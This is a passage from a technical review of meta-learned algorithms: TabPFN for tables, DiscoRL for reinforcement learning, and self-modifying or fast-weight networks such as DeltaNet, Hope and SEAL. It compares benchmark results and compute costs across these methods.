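The scores run from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best, so a large gap in the table can reflect a small difference in accuracy. The consistency of the results is more informative than the size of the gaps. Untuned TabPFN beat tuned CatBoost on both classification and regression. On classification, it also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, even after AutoGluon had run for four hours. On regression, TabPFN needed some tuning to beat AutoGluon.

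Untuned TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories, which Hollmann and colleagues describe as a speedup of 5,140 times over four hours of tuning. That figure leaves out meta-training, which took two weeks on eight GPUs. At four hours saved per table, TabPFN would make up that time after about 84 new tables, ignoring the difference between the GPUs and the eight processor cores that the baselines used. Anyone can download the weights, and every user's table is a new task, so amortization works here in a way it did not for VeLO.

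TabPFN also transferred well from the artificial tables it was trained on to real ones, and to tables with about five times as many rows as any in meta-training. But the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of rows, and Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better on larger tables. TabPFN was also slow at repeated predictions, taking 0.2 seconds for each one with a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

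### TabPFN in 2026

Later versions removed much of the size limit. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, released the newest version in September 2026 and lists these limits in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| TabPFN-v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 |
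| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives lower limits for TabPFN-2.5 (50,000 rows) and TabPFN-3 (200 columns on its largest tables).

Prior Labs reports that a slower, more accurate variant of its TabPFN-3.5 model ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular data. The standard model takes a fifth of the time of a recent version of AutoGluon and leads it by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

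Results on harder tests are more mixed. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets, many of which are closer to practical use than the standard benchmarks. In some, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Pretrained table models like TabPFN matched or beat the alternatives on most datasets up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks remained better on grouped data and on larger tables.

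Several members of that team work with or for Prior Labs, so the comparison isn't independent, though its conclusion doesn't favor the company. It also provides little evidence about TabPFN on large tables, because the researchers did not run TabPFN-2.6, the version they tested, on more than 100,000 rows and used the scores of an untuned random forest instead. Prior Labs has since run TabPFN-3.5 on the same benchmark, where it ranks first overall, but tuned conventional networks are still ahead on grouped, time-ordered and large data.

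In an independent study from ETH Zurich, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight pretrained table models on 171 datasets. The best, Google's TabFM, outperformed tuned boosted trees. Google released TabFM in June 2026 (Kong and Das, 2026, *Introducing TabFM*), so a second developer has now succeeded with pretraining on artificial tables. Medical data may be less favourable. Another 2026 comparison states its finding in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

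Cannistraci and Vogt mainly studied how much of each network is necessary. When they replaced half of a network's transformer blocks with a single linear formula, the median drop in score was at most 0.002, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of hospital records, TabPFN-3's score dropped by only 0.009 with one block left. Removing the blocks without substituting the formula ruined most of the models, so the blocks do contribute something, but it is simple. The learning procedure that meta-training found may therefore be much simpler than the network that carries it out.

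### Short tasks in unlimited supply

TabPFN comes closest to refuting Byrnes's view that people can work out good learning algorithms for themselves. Specialists had refined boosted trees for two decades, yet an outer loop running on eight consumer GPUs produced a better algorithm for small tables. But Byrnes also wrote that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run, and TabPFN's inner loop is one of those. Scoring it on a training table takes one pass through a small network, so ordinary backpropagation gives its exact gradient on each table, without truncation or evolution strategies. VeLO's inner runs, by contrast, lasted up to 200,000 steps, and each yielded only a single noisy score.

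The supply of tasks differs just as much. Metz and colleagues had to assemble VeLO's tasks from existing datasets and model types, and MAML trains on 64 classes in miniImageNet. TabPFN's generator produced 130 million different tables and could have produced more indefinitely. The tables were all synthetic, so no test data could have leaked into meta-training.

People still did much of the design work, but they did it in the generator. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the generator to produce more tables with grouped rows, many columns, or categories with many possible values. Results on real tables of those kinds improved, although the company had also changed the network. TabPFN learns well from the kinds of table that people thought to simulate, and tables generated from random networks of cause and effect resemble many real ones.

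Kirsch and colleagues noted that it is hard to generate tasks that are both varied and structured like real ones. This is especially hard for large language model training, because each inner task would be a long, expensive training run.

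## DiscoRL: a learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many hand-designed rules also train a value function $v$, which predicts the total future reward. The usual target for the prediction $v(s_t)$ is

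$$r_t + \gamma\,v(s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The target contains the agent's own next prediction, so news of a distant reward spreads backwards over many updates. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, introduced DiscoRL. VeLO, which did badly on reinforcement learning, replaced only the optimizer. DiscoRL replaces the rule that determines how the policy should change and what else the agent should learn to predict. An ordinary optimizer then makes the weight changes.

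### How the rule works

A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy $\pi$ and two sets of predictions, $y$ and $z$, that have no preset meaning. The predictions in $y$ depend only on the situation, while $z$ has separate numbers for each possible action. A second network, the meta-network, sets the targets for $\pi$, $y$ and $z$.

The meta-network is an LSTM that reads a short stretch of the agent's experience backwards, so the target for each step can depend on what happened next. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended, but not the images on the screen. The same meta-network can therefore train agents in games that look entirely different. The agent moves its outputs towards the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$ by lowering the loss

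$$D(\hat\pi,\pi) + D(\hat y,y) + D(\hat z,z) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The last term, $L_{\text{aux}}$, trains a value function and a prediction about the agent's own policy, both with targets that people designed.

At the start, the meta-network's weights $\theta$ are random, so its targets are useless. The outer loop improves them by running a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. If $w$ is an agent's weights and $J$ its expected total reward, the chain rule gives the outer gradient as

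$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta}\,\nabla_w J\right]$$

The first factor measures how a change in the meta-network would have changed the agent's weights, and the second measures how those weights affect the reward. DeepMind computed the first factor by passing gradients back through 20 agent updates. This truncation risks the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described, because an agent's lifetime contains far more than 20 updates. However, the agents kept training from one 20-update window to the next, so the outer loop also learned from late stages of training.

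After meta-training, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and it trains new agents from scratch.

### Results on games

DeepMind discovered the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it to train new agents on the same games. Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. DeepMind summarized the scores across games with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Disco57 scored 13.86, higher than every hand-designed rule in the comparison, including DeepMind's MuZero, which took more computing time.

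Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, although it had not trained on them. In NetHack, a dungeon game with very long episodes, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, even though it did not use the hand-made subtasks that competitors could use.

The second rule, Disco103, was trained on a larger set of environments that included the Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human-level performance on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero's performance on the puzzle game Sokoban. Neither rule was trained on Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban, so these results are better evidence of transfer than the Atari score. Researchers also developed the hand-designed rules with Atari in mind, but they did not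 optimize them by gradient descent on all 57 games.

The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or three full agent lifetimes of 200 million steps each. A human researcher could easily use more than that per game just to tune an existing rule. But the figure counts only the experience in one successful run, not in preliminary experiments. Each step also took more compute than in ordinary training because the outer loop had to work backwards through the agents' updates.

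Disco57's meta-training used 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours, and Disco103's used 2,048 for 60 hours. Each chip has two cores, so Disco103 took 61,440 chip-hours, about a fiftieth of VeLO's total. Those chips could have performed at most 2.7 × 10²² FLOP in that time, less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. Grok 4's training used over 18,000 times that maximum.

### What changed after LPG

The scale and choice of environments may have made a large difference to DiscoRL, judging by its predecessor. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced that predecessor, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which also used a backward LSTM to set targets for predictions with no preset meaning. LPG was meta-trained on 15 toy environments, ten of which were small grid-worlds where the agent moves between squares to collect objects. In the other five, the first action determined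 a reward that arrived only at the end of the episode.

LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed rule, on most of these toy tasks. It transferred surprisingly well to Atari, where its agents outperformed humans on 14 games, though it remained behind A2C overall. However, the researchers used results on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the final version of LPG, so the transfer was not quite from toy tasks alone.

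| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 15 toy tasks | 57 Atari games | 103 games and 3D tasks |
| Agents in parallel | 960 | 128 | 206 |
| Agent updates per window | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| TPU core-hours | 384 (v2) | 65,536 (v3) | 122,880 (v3) |

Disco57 used about 170 times as many core-hours as LPG, on faster chips. It reached its best rule after about 34 billion steps of experience, compared with about 10 billion for LPG's meta-training, so most of the increase came from using more compute per step. Disco57's agents used large networks to interpret images, while LPG's mostly looked up their situation in a table.

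DeepMind also gave DiscoRL more freedom in what it could learn. LPG updates the policy with a single number that raises or lowers the probability of the action taken. DiscoRL sets a target for the whole policy and adds predictions about each action. It also has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training, which lets the rule adapt to how that training is going.

The harder environments seem to have mattered too. A rule that DeepMind discovered on 57 grid-worlds did much worse on Atari than Disco57, and the number of environments can't explain the gap because it was the same for both. But Disco57 had trained on the test games, which could explain the gap just as well as the difficulty of its environments. Disco103's better results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are a fairer test of whether varied environments help, though its meta-training also used nearly twice as many core-hours.

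### How much the outer loop discovered

Like TabPFN, DiscoRL is strong evidence against Byrnes's confidence in human designers. People had been designing reinforcement learning rules for decades, and an outer loop produced a better one for Atari in less than three days.

However, DiscoRL still relies on a value function with a hand-designed target. LPG had no value function and had to learn a substitute. Oh et al. showed that LPG's learned predictions contained almost enough information to reconstruct the true values, and that LPG had developed its own form of bootstrapping. An outer loop can therefore rediscover the central idea of the field, but the designers of DiscoRL, the more successful system, built that idea in. They also chose the agent's architecture, the form of the loss and the meta-training method.

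DiscoRL's other predictions also seem to contribute. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues found that these predictions often spike before large rewards and contain information about how random the agent's future choices will be. Changing the later predictions also changed the current targets, so the rule bootstraps from predictions whose meaning nobody defined.

All of DeepMind's environments were simulations, where agents can practise for hundreds of millions of steps and start again whenever they fail. The agents also chose from a limited set of actions. A robot has to choose continuous movements and can't practise nearly as fast, so the Atari results don't show that a similar search would work for robots.

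Hand-designed agents have also continued to improve since DeepMind made its comparison. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares a new one with the established agents DreamerV3 and MEME on the full set of Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) introduces Wayfarer, which matched or beat DreamerV3 on a harder selection of games when scores were averaged over all of training. Neither comparison shows whether Disco57 still leads, because the first does not include it and the second uses different games and a different scoring method.

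### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released its meta-training code and Disco103's weights, so others can use the rule without repeating the meta-training. Tests by others in 2026 were much smaller than DeepMind's and had mixed results.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) reran the discovery procedure with less than 1% of Disco57's experience to test whether randomly generated games could replace human-made ones, much as TabPFN's artificial tables replaced real ones. Random neural networks determined how each game responded to actions and gave rewards. Gaspard kept 16 games in which a standard learner could do better than simple repeated actions. Meta-training on them took about 616 GPU-hours.

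Gaspard then used the new rule, also called GREMLIN, to train small agents on six familiar tasks for 4 million steps each. The table compares their average scores with those of agents trained by the meta-network before it was trained, by Disco103 and by DQN, a hand-designed rule that DeepMind introduced in the 2010s. Higher scores are better. Acrobot scores are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

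| Task | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained meta-network on every task, so the procedure works outside DeepMind and can extract something useful from random games. But DQN beat GREMLIN on all six tasks and Disco103 on four.

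Disco103's result on Breakout looks especially poor given that Breakout was one of the games in its meta-training. However, DeepMind's agents were large, learned from images and trained for 200 million steps, while Gaspard's were small and received the contents of the game console's memory. Gaspard also trained them with one fixed step size and had them sample actions from their policies during testing, while the DQN agents always took the action they rated highest. Disco103 might have done better with more tuning or longer training, but the results suggest that people can't simply apply it to any agent.

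*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines what Disco103's memory contributes. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling object, Disco103 worked well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset its memory after every update, it worked only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. This learned ability to handle rewards of different sizes is useful because some hand-designed rules need extra steps to do so.

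Luo also reversed the effects of the actions in Catch partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, but DQN was still learning from a large store of experience collected before the change. When Luo gave both rules stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly faster. On DeepSea, a test of exploration, Disco103 handled problems of the same depth as DQN and A2C.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train agents that had to cooperate, which was not part of its meta-training. In the cooking game Overcooked, its agents scored 9.96 on average with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for multiple agents. MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with, so they had learned habits that suited only those partners. In a short navigation experiment, Disco103's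 team improved, but its own agent did slightly worse when paired with its original, untrained partner. Disco103 and MAPPO used different networks and stores of experience, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the rules alone.

### Which search method suits which rule

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared meta-training a neural network with several other ways to find a new rule. In one, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, proposed new rules as code and revised them based on the results. In another, called distillation, a second network or a short formula was fitted to imitate the first network.

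The language model did well when the rule had a few inputs that were easy to understand. In one test, it proposed versions of the part of PPO, a popular hand-designed rule, that discourages large changes to the policy. These versions did worse than the learned networks on the environments used in the search but better on unfamiliar ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For a simple optimizer, the language model's proposals were the best by a wide margin. The language model also needed far fewer training runs than meta-training.

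The method failed badly on OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning whose inputs include how long training has lasted and how many of the network's units have become inactive. Many of its proposals produced errors, and it could not combine all the inputs into a good rule. When it started from Adam, its best proposal was little more than Adam with different step sizes for different layers. The researchers did not try the method on LPG because they had no suitable hand-designed rule to start from.

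Distilling a learned network into another of the same size sometimes improved transfer without new experience in the environments. Distilling it into a formula worked poorly when it had more than a few inputs. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend language models when a good starting rule exists and users can tune its settings for each environment, and meta-trained networks when a rule has many inputs.

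This guidance implies that a rule like DiscoRL's still requires meta-training. But Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and o3-mini dates from early 2025. Later models write much better code, so the failures on OPEN are weak evidence about what language models can do in late 2026.

### Attempts on language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models, so a better rule could be valuable there. People have begun to try, but no published result is comparable to DiscoRL's on Atari. *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes converting Disco103 to PyTorch to experiment with language models, but reports no results from those experiments.

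DiscoRL's design is a poor fit for training large language models. It makes separate predictions for every possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Meta-training a new rule on large language models would also mean passing gradients back through many updates of billions of weights.

Researchers have instead searched for changes to GRPO, a hand-designed rule that has a language model write several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) uses evolution strategies to learn one part of GRPO, the measure of how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour. This is two-level training, but people still design the rest of the rule.

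Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had language models propose and test 64 variants of GRPO on mathematical reasoning. The best variant raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the number that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). That gain could be partly due to chance, particularly because this variant was the best of 64. The search needed no gradients through the training runs, and it produced code changes that people could read and reuse.

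## Networks that change their own weights

DiscoRL's meta-network trains a separate agent, and its own weights stay fixed after meta-training. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two designs in which weights keep changing while the network runs. In the 1991 design, a slow network trained by gradient descent reads a sequence and continually changes the weights of a second, fast network. These fast weights serve as a memory of the sequence. The self-referential network of 1992 and 1993 is a single network with special inputs and outputs for reading and changing any of its own weights, one at a time, including the weights that control the changes.

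Such a network could in principle learn to learn, then learn to do that better, and so on. Thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, wrote in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) that there had been few if any practical studies of the idea. Their version combines the self-referential network with newer work on fast weights.

### The delta rule

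Fast weights usually store pairs of vectors, a key and a value. Multiplying the weight matrix by a key retrieves the value stored under it. The original method simply added each new pair to the matrix, so a second value stored under the same key got mixed up with the first. DeltaNet, a 2021 design from Schlag and colleagues, corrects the old value instead. It uses the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960:

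$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The slow network computes the key $k_t$, the new value $v_t$ and the learning rate $\beta_t$ from each input. $W_{t-1}k_t$ is the value already stored.

Suppose the matrix returns (2, 3) for the key (1, 0) and (1, 5) for the key (0, 1). The new value for the first key is (4, 1), and the learning rate is 0.5. The new value minus the stored one is (2, −2), and half of that is (1, −1), so the update is

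$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first key now returns (3, 2), halfway between the old value and the new one. A learning rate of 1 would have replaced the old value completely, while the original additive method would have returned their sum, (6, 4). The second key still returns (1, 5), because the two keys are perpendicular. A 2×2 matrix has room for only two perpendicular keys, so storing a value under any third key would change what at least one of the others returns. Larger matrices have room for more keys, but still a limited number.

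The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wk-v\rVert^2$ has the gradient $(Wk-v)k^{\top}$, and subtracting $\beta$ times this gradient gives the formula above. A DeltaNet layer therefore runs an inner training loop with one step per token. The slow network supplies the data and step sizes for this loop, and the outer loop is the ordinary training of the slow network.

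### Learning rates and training data from the same matrix

Irie and colleagues replaced the slow and fast networks with one matrix that does both jobs. Leaving out a function that normalizes the vectors, each step is

$$y_t,\,k_t,\,q_t,\,\beta_t = W_{t-1}x_t$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(W_{t-1}q_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The matrix turns the input $x_t$ into an output $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning rate, which the function $\sigma$ keeps between 0 and 1. Applying the matrix to the query gives the new value. Each update can change the parts of the matrix that produce later keys, queries and learning rates. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, $W_0$.

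On the 5-way miniImageNet tests, this self-referential matrix scored 47.0% with one example per class and 61.4% with five. DeltaNet scored 47.0% and 62.7%, and the published MAML scores are 48.7% and 63.1%. Self-reference helped more when the task changed partway through. After a switch from handwritten characters to miniImageNet photographs, the self-referential matrix classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with DeltaNet's 50.4%.

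Irie and colleagues also trained agents on six ProcGen games at once. The table shows average scores on the training levels and on new levels.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-referential design without weight changes | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Both networks with changing weights outperformed the others. The evidence that self-reference improves on ordinary fast weights is weaker, because the 1.4-point gap on new levels is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Although the matrix could set its own learning rates, they varied little, staying between 0.50 and 0.65 in these games.

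### Hope

Google has tested self-modification at a larger scale. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds, with ordinary training as the slowest. Hope, a language model built on this principle, has two main parts.

The first is a self-modifying memory based on Titans, an earlier Google design whose memory is a small neural network that trains on the text as the model reads it. Titans uses fixed weights to compute the keys, values and learning rates for this training. In Hope, further small networks produce them, along with a retention rate that determines how much of the old memory to keep. These networks continue to learn during reading. Each one also makes its own training target by processing the current value $v_t$. In the simplest case, where each memory $M$ is a matrix, the update is

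$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t\left(M_{t-1}k_t - M_{t-1}v_t\right)k_t^{\top}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the retention rate and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The last term is the delta rule with $M_{t-1}v_t$ as the new value. The first term fades the whole memory and further weakens whatever it holds under the current key.

The second part is a chain of feed-forward blocks that change at different speeds. In an ordinary Transformer, these blocks store much of what the model learned in training and stay fixed during use. Hope updates each block after a set number of tokens, using the gradient of a loss such as next-token prediction. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it. In one experiment, updating the slowest block every 2,000 tokens worked nearly as well as updating it every 512, and took less compute.

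Hope can change the numbers that go into its learning rule, which is a much narrower ability than inventing a new rule. People chose the update formula, the loss and the schedule for each block, and none of these changes while the model runs. Google's *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the design more ambitiously, as having "infinite, looped learning levels".

### How much Hope gained

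Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and its rivals from scratch at two sizes. The smaller models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the larger models' perplexity on Wikipedia text and their average accuracy on eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. The last column gives the same average for the smaller models.

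| Model | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy (%), 1.3B | Accuracy (%), 760M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 17.92 | 53.38 | 50.11 |
| DeltaNet | 18.62 | 51.39 | 49.63 |
| RWKV-7 | 18.44 | 55.30 | 50.55 |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.82 | 51.68 |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.04 | 52.28 |

Transformer++ is an improved Transformer, and RWKV-7 is a recurrent model, which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. At the larger size, Hope scored 4.7 percentage points higher than the Transformer and 1.2 points higher than Titans. Both margins were about twice those at 760 million weights, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Individual test scores were also noisy. On one of the eight tests, the larger Transformer scored 3.3 points lower than the smaller one.

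The gains are modest for such an ambitious design. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* also describes Hope's margin as small. Titans, which has no self-modifying learning process, had already achieved most of the improvement over the Transformer.

Hope did worse than the Transformer at retrieving exact details from a text. The Transformer scored higher on all six recall tests, with 67.3 to Hope's 41.9 on one of them. On a test with several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the Transformer scored 61.4 and Hope scored 14.8. Hope, like an LSTM, has to compress all its input. When Behrouz and colleagues combined the multi-speed blocks with ordinary attention, the score rose to 60.8.

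Removing the multi-speed blocks from Hope raised its perplexity, averaged over two datasets, from 12.24 to 13.04. Perplexity rose to 13.90 when the map that produces the values stayed fixed during reading, and to 13.77 when the map for the keys did. Both results are worse than Titans' average of 13.51, so adapting these maps seems important to Hope's advantage.

The tests of learning over time mostly used a different model. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights, made their feed-forward blocks update at several speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. When new categories of text arrived one after another, these models classified them better than Llama models that had the same extra training but could only learn in context. When the task was learning to translate two unfamiliar languages in sequence, in-context learning alone lost most of its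 benefit, while a version with three extra memory levels lost much less. The modified models used ordinary attention instead of the self-modifying memory, so the results support multi-speed updates rather than self-reference. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved forgetting in general.

Training a Transformer with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one four-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full Hope design on a larger language model since. *HOPE*, by the Hugging Face user smallhours19, describes an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million weights that trained in about seven GPU-hours. Google had released no code or weights, and the reproduction needed stabilizing measures that the original paper does not mention. The reproduction shows that other people can train the design, but it is far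 too small to confirm Google's margins.

### The stability problem

Self-modification can make the memory unstable, because each memory helps to produce the quantities that determine its next update. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, ran into this problem in September 2026 when they adapted Hope to images. Collecting the terms in the matrix version of Hope's update gives

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[\alpha_t I - \eta_t(2k_t - v_t)k_t^{\top}\right]$$

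Every step multiplies the memory by the matrix in brackets. If that matrix repeatedly stretches the memory, the memory grows out of control, much as gradients explode in long unrolls. For example, suppose the memory is a single number, with a retention rate of 0.9, a learning rate of 1, a key of 1 and a value of −1. The bracket equals 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, and ten steps would make the memory more than 1,600 times larger.

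Peng and colleagues prevented this by capping the learning rate. Part of the multiplier comes from the difference between the key and the value, and the cap keeps the size of this part below $1-\alpha_t$. If the memory retains 90% of its contents, for example, that part must stay below 10%. A second limit controls the rest of the multiplier. They proved that, with both limits, the memory's overall size cannot grow as the model reads an image. Training diverged early without the cap, but removing the second limit did not affect accuracy.

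The stabilized model worked well, but its advantages were small. The largest version, with 91 million weights, classified 85.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 85.5% for the best competing models. In a smaller model, preventing self-modification by fixing the maps for keys, values, learning rates and retention reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 81.7%.

### Temporary and lasting changes

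The weight changes in DeltaNet, the self-referential matrix and VisionHOPE last for only one input or one episode of a game. The same is true of most test-time training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that trains on a long document while reading it. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to store older information in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a step of gradient descent on its own next-token predictions. The step changes only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training.

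The outer loop chooses starting weights $W_0$ that will do well with these updates. In the simplest version, with one update per token, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $W_{t-1}$ is the weights after training on the tokens before it. This is MAML's idea with documents as the tasks. Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens, a larger test than Hope's. Their loss improved with longer documents about as much as that of a Transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times as fast. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reduces the work further by calculating the weight changes directly from stored activations, without sending gradients back through every adapted layer.

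Lasting changes are harder, because new learning can overwrite old. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it, and ordinary fine-tuning on those statements changes its weights. An outer reinforcement learning loop tests the updated model on questions about the passage, then trains the original model to write more material like the versions that helped most.

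Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking it questions about encyclopedia passages it could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after learning one passage or 200.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
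| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the material the model wrote was slightly more useful than material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model. Much of the gain came simply from rewriting the passage, which the model could already do before the reinforcement learning.

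In a second test, a small Llama model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which settings to use for training on them. Its choices succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time.

SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages still fell gradually as it learned new ones. Each candidate update took 30 to 45 seconds to test, and the outer loop needed a set of questions for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a system could in principle run any code to change itself, but that SEAL only chooses data and settings for a fixed training method. SEAL therefore makes lasting changes to its weights without changing its learning rule.

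### Fast weights in released models

Delta-rule layers are now common in large open-weight models. They belong to the linear attention family that Jet-Nemotron used to speed up generation. Current versions add a way to forget:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\left(v_t - W_{t-1}D_t k_t\right)k_t^{\top}$$

The matrix $D_t$ shrinks old memories before the correction. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, Gated DeltaNet shrinks everything by the same factor, while Kimi Delta Attention uses different factors for different parts of the key.

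According to Qwen's model card, the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion weights, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. The 9-billion-weight version has the same ratio. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, uses Kimi Delta Attention. Its model card says that 69 of its 93 attention layers use the delta rule. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its training compute as Kimi K2 did, but attributes the gain to several changes in architecture, data and training combined.

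*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison. It describes another model that uses three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every full-attention layer. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points, a useful gain that came from people refining the formula.

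Not every developer has adopted these layers. *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* notes that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use a compressed form of ordinary attention instead. The models that use the delta rule also keep some full attention, which is better at retrieving exact details.

| Kind of change | Examples | How long it lasts | Used in released models? |
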